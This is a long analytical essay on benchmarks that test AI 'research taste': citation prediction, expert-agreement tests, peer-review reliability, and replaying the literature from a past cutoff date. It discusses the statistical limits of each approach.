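The result for 2025 papers is the most convincing because it rules out the simplest form of cheating, which is using training data that shows which papers became famous. That data might cover a 2017 paper, but it can't cover papers that appeared after the model's release. On 194 pairs from after both base models came out, the trained models still scored 80.4% and 81.4%.

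The 88.5% result on transfer to peer-review scores is less impressive than it looks, because the models only had to tell papers that reviewers rated highly from papers they wanted to reject. Tong and colleagues used submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, kept only the best-rated and worst-rated tenth from each year, and dropped those on which reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence. The median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The smaller model's improvement in biology, which was absent from the training data, amounts to five pairs.

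### Training an idea generator against the judge

Tong and colleagues call the trained model Scientific Judge. They used the smaller version to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research. The Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The Judge compares every idea with each of the other seven and predicts which of the two would get more citations. An idea's reward is the share of these comparisons that it wins, and training makes the Thinker more likely to produce ideas like the winners.

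For each of 200 papers, a Thinker and the same model before this training each proposed one idea, and three other language models voted on which idea would get more citations. The reported win rates are 81.5% for a larger Thinker and 76.5% for a smaller one. No human researcher proposed a competing idea, and nobody carried out any of the ideas.

Citation data explains only part of the improvement. When an untrained model replaced the Judge, the larger Thinker still beat its earlier version 73.0% of the time. The larger Thinker was also compared with GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which served as the voters too. Its ideas won 54.2% of these comparisons on average, up from 30.3% before training, but only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro.

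The voters answered the same question, with the same wording, as the Judge did during training. The win rates therefore show that the Thinker learned to write proposals that language models expect to be cited. Tong and colleagues defend the voting on the grounds that the three models together get 84.4% on SciJudgeBench, but that benchmark tests them on published papers. The evidence on untried ideas is discouraging, since Si and colleagues found no positive correlation between ratings of their AI ideas before and after execution.

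### How well people predict citations

Peer reviewers provide a rough human baseline. In 2014, the organisers of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Seven years later, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 submissions with the logarithm of each paper's citation count.

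If scores and log citations both roughly follow a bell curve and have correlation r, the scores would put a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of random pairs in the right order. The last column below uses this formula.

| Reviewers' score | Papers | Correlation with citations | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, accepted papers | 414 | 0.05 (not significant) | 52% |
| Likely impact, accepted papers | 414 | 0.16 | 55% |
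| Reviewer's confidence, accepted papers | 414 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Quality, rejected papers | 680 | 0.22 | 57% |

Reviewers could distinguish weak papers from decent ones to some extent, but their quality scores did not separate good papers from very good ones. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. The best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this reflects clear writing, which makes reviewers more confident and later makes a paper easier to cite.

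These figures are not directly comparable with the 82.7% on SciJudgeBench, so the difference does not show that the model is superhuman. The conversion covers all pairs, including near ties, while SciJudgeBench keeps only pairs with a wide gap. For papers two standard deviations apart in log citations, a correlation of 0.22 would give about 63% instead of 57%. The quality score was also not meant to forecast citations, and acceptance had already removed most of the low-scoring papers, which weakens any correlation among the rest. The same problem affects *TastyBench*, where every paper had at least 20 citations.

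Authors seem to predict which of their papers will be cited most better than reviewers do. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers with several submissions to the 2023 ICML conference to rank their own papers just after the deadline. Over 16 months, the papers that authors ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last. Among accepted papers, the averages were 27.4 and 13.8. Sorting by reviewers' final scores instead gave 25.6 and 17.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. Authors know things about their work that an abstract leaves out, but they may also promote their favourites more. Su and colleagues adjusted for early posting and for authors citing themselves, but not for every way to promote a paper.

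On a related task, experts did no better than chance. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which five specialists on each of five topics predicted how research ideas would turn out in experiments. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. The best specialists on each topic, picked with hindsight, were right 60.0% of the time, and the AI system was right 64.4% of the time.

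Specialists are probably easy to beat at guessing which of two abstracts will be cited more, and current models may already do it. A few hundred pairs and a dozen willing researchers would be enough to find out. Interpreting a win by the models would be harder.

### What a citation count rewards

A published abstract usually reports the results, which nobody has when choosing a direction. A system that reads "our method halves the error rate" only has to recognise a success, rather than predict one. This may explain why models did well on SciJudgeBench, which shows full abstracts, and badly on *TastyBench*, which removes the results. But *TastyBench* also uses a much smaller sample of more similar papers, so the contrast is only suggestive. Running SciJudgeBench again with the results removed from its abstracts would test whether they account for the difference.

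Even with the results removed from the papers, the sample would include only published work. It would miss directions that failed or that teams abandoned, so the test can't show whether a system would have warned against them.

Citations also partly reflect who wrote a paper and how many people work on its topic. To control for these effects, Tong and colleagues ran one extra test in which both papers in each pair were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and quarter. In another, the papers had closely related topics. Both Qwen3 models still improved by 8 to 12 points with training, so their gains came from more than recognizing prestigious groups or crowded fields.

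These controls can't remove the advantage of work that others can easily reuse. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the Judge correctly picks a new training algorithm over a method for generating training data, partly on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer. That reasoning is sensible for predicting citations, but it is a poor guide to value for anyone who wants something other than reusable tools. In the biomedical search example, other groups could download and cite software for following citations. A study of human oversight might do more to improve the accuracy of the answers but still get few citations, because repeating it would require many hospital specialists. A paper showing that a popular approach doesn't work may also get few citations, even if it saves other groups years of effort. Counting citations over a short period also penalises work whose value takes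 a long time to show.

Some newer benchmarks build these biases into the correct answer. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores 300 papers from six disciplines on an index of "academic taste". Citations make up 29.5% of the index, the prestige of the journal 15.3%, and the size and internationality of the team 10.1%. Together, these account for more than half of a paper's score. In some versions of the test, models can also query bibliographic databases about the papers, so part of the task is looking up information.

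### When AI systems write the citations

All of these tests rely on citations reflecting researchers' decisions to use or discuss somebody's work. As AI systems draft more literature reviews, some citations will instead reflect what a language model picked from a list.

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which papers AI models choose to cite. They took 120 real papers on one machine-learning topic, replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the dates and hid the citation counts. Eleven models from three companies then wrote short reviews, each citing at most 10 of 30 papers drawn at random. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of all citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. The models largely agreed on their favourites, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models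 from the same company. Eight human experts who chose from some of the same lists did not share a preference in this way.

The human evidence in this comparison is weak because one person did 41 of the 53 lists. The result also depends heavily on the limit of 10 citations. Without it, models cited most of what they were given and showed no detectable favouritism. The experiment covers only drafts on a single topic, not what researchers publish.

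If models share a preference for certain papers and also write many of the citations, a model can do well on a test of research taste by predicting citation counts from its own preferences. Its score would rise over the years without any improvement in its judgement, and the people it is compared with, who don't share the preference, would fall behind. Ye and colleagues raise a similar worry about feedback, citing earlier findings that models reproduce existing citation patterns and sometimes exaggerate them. Testers can reduce this problem by using papers whose citations mostly date from before about 2023, but current models have probably read about those papers already.

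### The most a high score could show

The best argument for citations is that no other source offers so many dated records of researchers using each other's work. Cortes and Lawrence, who concede that citations have flaws, value them as an objective measure that comes from the research community. A citation also takes up a little of its author's space and puts some of their credibility at stake, which makes it better evidence than a stranger's opinion. Citations allow larger tests than any trial could. The smaller trials in the previous section needed almost 400 projects and several years, while SciJudgeBench provides hundreds of thousands of comparisons for the price of running a model. For old papers, a test can count decades of citations without waiting for them.

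In the best case, a system would beat a panel of specialists on the same pairs of papers, all published after its training ended and with the results removed from the abstracts. This would show that the system predicts better than those specialists which published work in that field other researchers will cite within the time horizon. That skill is probably a useful part of choosing research problems.

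High accuracy at picking the more-cited paper in each pair would not show that Δ is above zero. The two papers had different executors and budgets, and neither the system nor the specialists had to decide whether to fund them. Accuracy, like any win rate, also ignores the size of each gap, so a system could score well and still miss the few papers that account for most of the citations. Testers can easily reduce this last problem by reporting the average number of citations of the papers each side picked and the share of the most-cited papers each side found.

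## Asking experts to rank proposals

Citation tests cover only published work. Experts can judge proposals that nobody has carried out, as they do when they review grant applications or choose projects for students. A tester gets their judgments within days and can include proposals that will later fail or never start.

There are two ways to use the experts. In an agreement test, they say which of two proposals is better, and the AI system scores a point if it picks the same one. The experts' choices count as the correct answers, so the test measures how well the system predicts their opinions. In a blind comparison, the system and human researchers both write proposals, and the experts choose between them without knowing who wrote which. The system can do better than the human researchers in this test, but only in the experts' opinion.

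### Agreement with safety researchers

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built an agreement test for AI safety research. They started from 93 human-written proposals for a fellowship programme at Anthropic and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. After filtering these questions and adding some of their own, they had 45. The model then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in all.

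Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and stated how confident they were. Four researchers read each set of three proposals, first alone and then in pairs. The pairs discussed their disagreements, and then each researcher revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

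To see how reliable the scores were, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

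The increase in agreement from 53% to 68% reflects both discussion and a filter for strong confidence. Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion, but people's confidence seems to have become more informative. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so averaging alone does not explain the full increase.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, and one researcher supplied the answers to 38 of them. The other researchers' scores matched the answers 77% of the time, which they use as their estimate of human accuracy. That estimate could have been from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs Baig and colleagues dropped to meet the ten-pair limit.

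The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others scored between 41% and 59%. Because the test has few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. Stronger models have come out since the test appeared in August 2026.

Some of the models' errors came from judging how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, which the instructions told them not to do. They did this when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs from different questions but only 31% of the 18 pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

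Other errors look more like differences in preference. When Baig and colleagues asked five models to rate the proposals' importance, the ratings correlated strongly with the models' own choices (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as more novel, so the models could apparently detect a quality the researchers liked, but they gave it almost no weight in their own choices.

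Readers of the benchmark objected that the models worked alone, while the researchers could discuss their judgements and agreed no better than chance until they did. The benchmark's creators replied that giving a model more time to reason is a fairer equivalent of discussion than staging a conversation, because a capable model should make better use of the time. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% with more reasoning. The creators accepted that it would be more precise to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

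That concession matters because a laboratory deciding whether to rely on a model may be comparing it with one busy researcher. The reply also doesn't account for what a second person knows. In 9% of the disagreements, one researcher was unaware of relevant earlier work. A model can't fix that kind of gap by thinking for longer, though it might by searching the literature or talking to a different model.

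### The ceiling on agreement scores

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each expert picks it 70% of the time, and that experts make their errors independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. A perfect system agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, so it scores only 70%. For a system with accuracy s and an expert with accuracy a,

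agreement = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)

| System | True accuracy | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Is as good as the expert | 70% | 58% |
| Is better than the expert | 85% | 64% |
| Is perfect | 100% | 70% |
| Copies the expert, errors included | 70% | 100% |

An expert and a perfect system differ by 30 points in accuracy but only 12 points in agreement. Showing that the 85% system beats an expert would take about 520 pairs, even if the tester already knew the expert's agreement rate exactly. A bigger problem, shown in the last row, is that a system that has learned an expert's habits can score higher than a perfect one. In this example, any score reliably above 70% would therefore be evidence of imitation.

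The 77% in TASTE is how often the researchers agreed, not how often they were right. By the same arithmetic, if they were equally reliable and made independent errors, each would be right about 87% of the time, and a perfect system would score 87%. Fable 5's score of 60% would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%, well below the researchers'. The researchers' first impressions agreed 53% of the time, so a perfect system would score only 62% against them, and without the filtering the test could hardly have distinguished Fable 5 from a perfect judge.

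However, filtering keeps the pairs on which a researcher felt sure and saw a large difference. If a system has better taste than experts, that should show mostly on the pairs where experts are unsure, which the filter removes.

Agreement can still reveal superior judgement if the system's errors are independent of the experts'. The sign to look for is a system that agrees with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other. With two experts and a system, a tester can even estimate the system's accuracy without knowing any right answers. Write c for twice the agreement minus one. Then

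(2s − 1)² = c(system, expert 1) × c(system, expert 2) / c(expert 1, expert 2)

If the system agrees with each expert 66% of the time and the experts agree with each other 58% of the time, this gives 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, so s is 90%. Larger panels also raise the ceiling. The majority of five such experts is right 84% of the time, and the majority of fifteen 95%.

None of this holds when experts share errors. People trained in the same field may overrate the same fashionable topics. If each expert is right on a fraction a of pairs, and the correlation between two experts' errors is ρ, they agree on a fraction 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ) of pairs. Once ρ exceeds 1 − 1/(2a), they agree with each other more often than with a perfect system, so the perfect system looks worse than an ordinary expert. For experts who are right 70% of the time, that threshold is about 0.29.

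Shared blind spots can make a system look better than it is, because language models learn from what experts write and may pick up the same ones. A tester can't tell from agreement figures alone whether the system judges proposals well or repeats the experts' errors. Adding experts doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

### A model trained on journal decisions

One way to avoid the noise in individual opinions is to use the decisions of a whole field. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) took 120 recent management papers from 19 journals. Two of the three researchers had sorted the journals into four tiers of quality. They reduced each paper to its research question and theoretical framing, without methods, results or names, and asked people and models to guess the tier. They also trained models on 4,479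 other papers labelled in the same way.

| Who judged | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Untuned models, average of 11 | 31.1% |
| Best untuned model | 38.8% |
| 48 editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| The same editors, by majority vote | 41.6% |
| 174 junior researchers, by majority vote | 40.8% |
| Best tuned model | 59.2% |

The tuned model's lead over the editors is large, but part of it comes from having learned where the boundaries between tiers lie. The editors agreed moderately on which papers were better but hardly at all on which tier each belonged to. The untuned models were too lenient, and six of the 11 never used the lowest tier. When asked only to pick the better of two papers, a tuned model got 84.3% right and the best untuned one 78.7%. The editors did not do this task, so nobody knows whether the tuned model ranks papers better than they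 do.

The model predicts a field's collective verdict better than individual editors in that field do. This is useful because a journal's decision combines several people's opinions and is probably less noisy than any one of them. But the test scores predictions against where each paper was published, which also depended on methods and results that neither the editors nor the models could see. A system with all the same prejudices as the top journals would also do very well on this test.

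Gong and colleagues call journal tier a proxy and warn that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work. Standards also change over time. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers, mainly because it put too many papers in the top tier. The tuned model may already be a better judge than an editor for a department that only wants papers in leading management journals, but the result is little help in estimating Δ, the average difference in value between the system's choices and people's, for anyone with a different standard of value.

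### Competing with a leading political scientist

In a blind comparison, experts' errors don't limit how high the system can score. For SnyderBench, published in November 2026, Hall and Myers asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to write 15 proposals each for studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model first read summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist and Hall's former advisor.

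The graders were language models and PhD candidates in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. They saw each AI proposal next to a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers and judged the designs and the research questions separately. Few other tests separate the design side of experiment choice from problem choice.

On design, GPT-4 won 9% of its comparisons. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't show whether the policy caused any difference between them. From January 2026, almost all the new models won more often than they lost. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule creates groups that a researcher can fairly compare. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a win rate of 93% on design. On questions, only Claude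 Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder, and every OpenAI model won less than half the time.

Both results need some discounting. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and the field's methods have improved since, so a good graduate student today might beat some of those designs too. Snyder also had to use existing data, while a proposal can assume that suitable data will be available. Si and colleagues' trial showed that AI ideas can lose their lead once somebody carries them out.

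The comparison of questions is biased the other way, against the models. Snyder's papers were included because they had become highly cited, so the models' ordinary output was compared with selected successes from a long career. The models could lose that comparison and still choose better questions than the median political scientist. A fairer test would let each model submit only its best proposal, or use new ideas that Snyder hasn't published, which Hall and Myers say they would like to try.

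The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, which is one reason Hall and Myers doubt that the quality of a question is objective. It could be a "relational good", something people value because a human made it, in which case a model would have no objective standard to meet. They say they don't yet know whether it is.

The blind design counts against the relational explanation, because graders who don't know which question came from a person can't prefer it for that reason unless they guess the source from the style. The lack of agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because graders can share a preference and still agree about as often as they would by chance. If each grader independently prefers Snyder's question 60% of the time, graders prefer the models' questions in only 40% of comparisons, yet two graders agree on 52% of pairs, close to the 50%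 expected by chance.

People can also disagree about something that has a definite answer. Two investors may disagree about which of two companies will grow faster over ten years, and one of them will turn out to be right. The researchers in TASTE agreed only 53% of the time at first, but this does not show that all safety proposals are equally good. Some disagreement is about values, though. In TASTE, 21% of disagreements arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and ease of completion differently, and fixing the standard of value in advance should remove some of those. The better conclusion from SnyderBench is that its graders could not reliably measure the quality of questions, which leaves open whether the questions differed in quality.

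Baig and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in two small blind comparisons. In one, AI proposals beat reworded human ones about half the time. But the graders also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the result would have looked much the same even if one side had been better. In the other, they picked two of 40 AI proposals and entered them in a real selection meeting in December 2025. Nobody noticed that a model had written them, and of the 74 proposals, one came 37th and the other came last.

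Graders with more time and knowledge might do better, but it is hard to hide from them which work came from an AI. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations", in which researchers who have spent months on a question assess an AI agent's attempt at it. They know far more about the question than someone who reads a proposal for ten minutes, but they also know that the work is AI-generated, and they may prefer the approach they took themselves. The method takes so much work that the study covered only two papers.

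### How reliable expert panels are

Research funders have studied expert judgement for much longer than AI developers have. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers showed no agreement about quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

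That was a hard test because the NIH had eventually funded every application. Some had won funding immediately and the others only after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, so reviewers had to tell excellent proposals from good ones. Reviewers agree more often on weak proposals. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) found that pairs of reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap arises because two people will agree less often about any rare category. More expertise didn't improve agreement on either kind of application.

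Measured reliability is higher when a study includes the full range of applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves, and found values from 0.50 to 0.65. Researchers usually call 0.75 good. Earlier studies put the reliability of a single reviewer between 0.17 and 0.37, and at those values, reaching 0.75 takes 6 to 15 reviewers per application. TASTE had four readers per proposal and took each answer from a single reader.

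The 2014 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same submissions, shows a similar mixture of signal and noise. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters, because the conference accepted roughly a quarter of submissions.

A reliable panel could still be wrong about the future, so it also matters whether its scores predict results. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that those scoring one standard deviation worse than average tended to collect 15% fewer citations. They also led to fewer high-impact publications (by 19%) and fewer follow-up patents (by 14%).

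Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, keeping only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%, where funding decisions usually fall. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one picked from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

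The two findings are compatible. Reviewers can recognise weak proposals and perhaps a few outstanding ones, but can hardly rank the good ones in between. Both analyses use citations, and both cover only funded grants, so neither shows what the rejected proposals would have achieved.

Research taste is hard to test this way because a capable system and a capable researcher will both mostly produce good proposals, which experts rank less consistently. Adding obviously poor proposals would increase agreement, but much of the system's score would then come from avoiding mistakes that no serious researcher would make. Testers should therefore report results separately for pairs in which both proposals passed an initial quality check.

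### Whether arguments help experts judge

Sometimes the system chooses a direction that the expert would have rejected. The choice may be wrong, or it may rest on something the expert missed. To find out, the expert can ask the system for its reasons. The expert can also judge a debate in which one AI system argues for that direction, another argues for an alternative, and each can attack the other's claims.

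Agreement after a discussion isn't enough to show that a choice is good. NIH (2017) presented results from the same research group as Pier's study, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual reviewers scored 0.08 before discussion. Discussion raised agreement within panels to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Members of a panel came to share a view, but the views differed from panel to panel. The overall fall in agreement between pairs in TASTE fits this pattern. An expert who adopts the AI's choice after a debate may therefore have been persuaded without learning anything true.

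Arguments should help most when a disagreement comes from a misunderstanding or from not knowing earlier work. Baig and colleagues used a model to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of cases, both had found it confusing in 6%, and one did not know the earlier work in 9%. A good argument could resolve most of these cases, which make up about a third of the total. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would happen, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. An argument can point to evidence in these cases, but only an experiment can settle them. Where researchers had different priorities, a debate can reveal this without showing that either side is mistaken.

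A system may also judge well without being able to give good reasons. When Gong and colleagues trained a model to reason in words before choosing a tier, it scored 40.3%, while the best model trained to answer directly scored 59.2%. This result comes from one training set-up in one field, but it suggests that a system could choose well and still lose a debate about its choice. The opposite danger is that a system argues fluently for a bad choice.

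A controlled test could separate information from persuasion. Experts would first choose between two research ideas on their own. The system would then argue for its real choice in a random half of the cases and for the idea it had rejected in the other half, without the experts knowing which. If 40% of the experts who initially disagreed switched to the system's real choice, and 35% switched to the idea it had rejected, almost all of the effect would be persuasion. Both ideas in each pair should be ones that somebody has tested without publishing the results, so that the tester can check whether the arguments made experts more accurate.

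Such a test would mostly cover experiment choice, where results arrive quickly. In a debate about a ten-year research programme, an expert can check the cited papers, the arithmetic and whether the work is feasible, but not whether anyone will need the result when the programme ends. A tester can still require each side to name an early finding that would count against its own direction. If the two sides name different findings, a small experiment may decide between the directions without the expert having to judge who argued better.

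## Replaying the literature from a past date

A replay limits the AI system to what was known at a past date, asks it what researchers should work on, and compares its answers with what they went on to publish. The later literature shows part of how past decisions turned out, whereas an expert ranking a new proposal has to guess what will come of it.

1. The tester picks a cutoff date, after which the system is meant to know nothing, and a horizon for the later papers.
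2. The tester freezes the literature at the cutoff and blocks web search and any other tool that reaches past it.
3. The system writes research directions of its own, or ranks a list of them.
4. Software finds the later papers most similar to each direction, and often a judge model then decides whether they describe the same idea.
5. The tester scores the matches, either by counting them or by how successful the matched papers became.

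Published papers also provide the human choices to compare with the AI system's, since each paper records a direction that somebody chose. This makes replays easy to run, but it means that people's choices are often both what the system is compared with and the standard used to score it.

### Scoring ideas by the papers they anticipate

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, ran this procedure on ten topics in AI with a cutoff of June 2023. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, wrote 200 ideas. For half of them it started from an existing paper and searched the earlier literature, and for the other half it got only the name of the topic. Software compared every idea with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. Each paper p had an impact score

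h(p) = 0.6 × c(p) + 0.4 × v(p)

where c(p) is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the most-cited paper in the pool gets 1 and the least-cited gets 0, and v(p) is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea's score is the highest h among the papers it matches, or zero if it matches none.

The ideas based on a literature search averaged 0.297, and the others averaged 0.119. A judge model rated the same two groups of ideas almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Jiang concludes that judge models fail to detect a real difference.

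Most of the gap arises because 81% of ideas matched at least one paper with the search, compared with 42% without it. Among ideas with a match, the average scores work out to about 0.37 with the search and 0.28 without. Even that difference may be an artefact, because ideas matched more papers each with the search, and the best of many papers tends to score higher than the best of a few. The gap also depends on how similar a paper must be to count as a match, growing from 1.1-fold at a lenient threshold to 3.8-fold at a strict one.

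Citations seem to play a small part in the score, which in practice mostly depends on whether somebody published something similar at a good venue. The median searched idea got 0.403, almost exactly what a paper at a leading conference gets with next to no citations.

Among the searched ideas, those that the judge model rated as more novel scored lower (a correlation of −0.29), which Jiang takes as a sign that language models overrate ideas that merely sound new. That may be true, but an original idea is also less likely to resemble anyone else's paper, so the correlation would be negative even if the judge were right about novelty. Jiang concedes that the method favours conformity, and that a score of zero may only mean that nobody pursued the idea within 30 months.

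A bigger problem is that Llama 3.3's training data run to December 2023, six months past the cutoff. Jiang describes these months as a safety margin, but a safety margin would require training data that end before June 2023. The training data may include some of the papers that the model was supposed to anticipate. This probably doesn't explain the difference between the two sets of ideas, because both came from the same model, but it undermines any claim that the model anticipated the research. Counting only papers from 2024 onwards would remove the overlap and still leave two years of results.

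### Comparing proposals with a whole field

HINDSIGHT compares one AI set-up with another, whereas *IdeaTaste* compares AI proposals with everything that a research community went on to publish. It froze the literature of four areas at the end of 2025: machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which learn to predict how an environment will behave. Agents built on six language models searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Researchers in each area published the human papers between January and August 2026, from 1,136 in automated research to 5,188 in machine-learning systems.

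The benchmark measures agreement in two ways. Citation matching measures how much each proposal's reference list overlaps with that of the most similar human paper, and how much each human paper's list overlaps with that of the most similar proposal. Idea matching breaks each document into its problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. A judge model then checks how many of these parts from the human papers appear in at least one proposal, and rarer agreements count for more.

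*IdeaTaste* measured the human level by scoring the 2026 papers against each other. The AI proposals reached about 26% of that level on citation matching and 18% on idea matching. The human level for ideas is itself only 11% to 14%, because researchers mostly work on different things. The AI proposals therefore covered about 2% of the ideas in the human papers.

Part of this gap comes from unequal conditions. Each group of agents wrote 300 proposals, far fewer than the number of papers, so a human paper had more human neighbours to match. *IdeaTaste* added proposals from two of the models until there were as many as papers, and matching rose only slightly. The agents also saw nothing after December, while someone who published in August 2026 could have read papers from that spring. Some of the 2026 papers must also come from the same research groups, which tend to repeat themselves. A fairer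 comparison would use proposals that researchers wrote from the same frozen literature, but nobody has asked researchers to write them.

The agents did better at finding a field's problems than its solutions. Llama 4 Scout, the model with the most matches, found the problem addressed in about 2% to 12% of human papers, depending on the area and on what information the agents had about it, but usually found the approach used in only 1% or 2%. People also agree with each other much more often on problems (19% to 28%) than on approaches (4% to 7%). In a separate comparison, the agents used most of the community's tasks and methods but combined them differently.

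The models that matched a field more closely did not write better proposals. Llama 4 Scout had the best matching score but the lowest overall rating from human reviewers, 22.5 out of 100, compared with 49.5 for the 2026 papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the worst at matching but had the highest rating of any model, 46.9. Each model's rating is based on only 16 proposals.

### Proposals that matched nothing

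A proposal without a match could be a bad idea or a good one that the field has missed. To find out which was more common, *IdeaTaste* had 11 reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing their source. Half of the proposals had a matching paper, and half of the papers had a matching proposal.

| Average score out of 100 | Papers with a match | AI proposals with a match | Papers without | AI proposals without |
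|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 50.0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 37.9 |
| Soundness | 50.0 | 40.6 | 49.7 | 36.5 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 69.0 | 54.2 | 72.4 | 46.6 |

*IdeaTaste* concludes that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. This is probably right for the average proposal, since reviewers thought the unmatched ones were less likely to work. But reviewers gave the matched and unmatched proposals almost the same overall rating, and there were only 48 unmatched ones. The human papers had an advantage, because the researchers had already done the work and dropped whatever failed. The review was also not blind in practice, since reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated.

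An average also gives little information about rare successes. If one unmatched proposal in 200 would lead to a major discovery, a sample of 48 has only about a one in five chance of including such a proposal, and the reviewers might not recognise it.

### What a match is worth

Vague ideas match more papers than specific ones. For *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built IdeaForecastBench, which moves the cutoff date forward one month at a time across 52 machine-learning topics. In each round, a model writes five ideas, and a judge model checks them against papers from roughly the next three months. With the best prompting method, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had at least one match in 95% of rounds, while the more capable GPT-4.1 had one in 76%.

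In another judging step, a model that saw the ideas but not the later papers rated Qwen2.5's ideas as much broader. Across all the models in that step, about 21% of the most specific ideas matched a later paper, compared with 41% of the broadest. Breadth might also explain why Llama 4 Scout matched so much in *IdeaTaste*, though nobody has checked. Li and colleagues can't say how much of Qwen2.5's lead comes from breadth, and they state that a match does not measure scientific value. A tester could get some idea of breadth's effect by matching the same proposals against papers from the year before the cutoff, since proposals that match those papers as well as later ones describe the field without predicting where it will go.

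*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this vagueness by having systems make decisions, many of them from fixed options. Its 500 tasks have cutoffs from late September 2025 onwards and include choosing which of several directions would gain momentum and ranking projects for a hypothetical team. It scores each answer separately on how well it matches later developments, how well the earlier literature supports it, and how persuasive a reviewer would probably find it.

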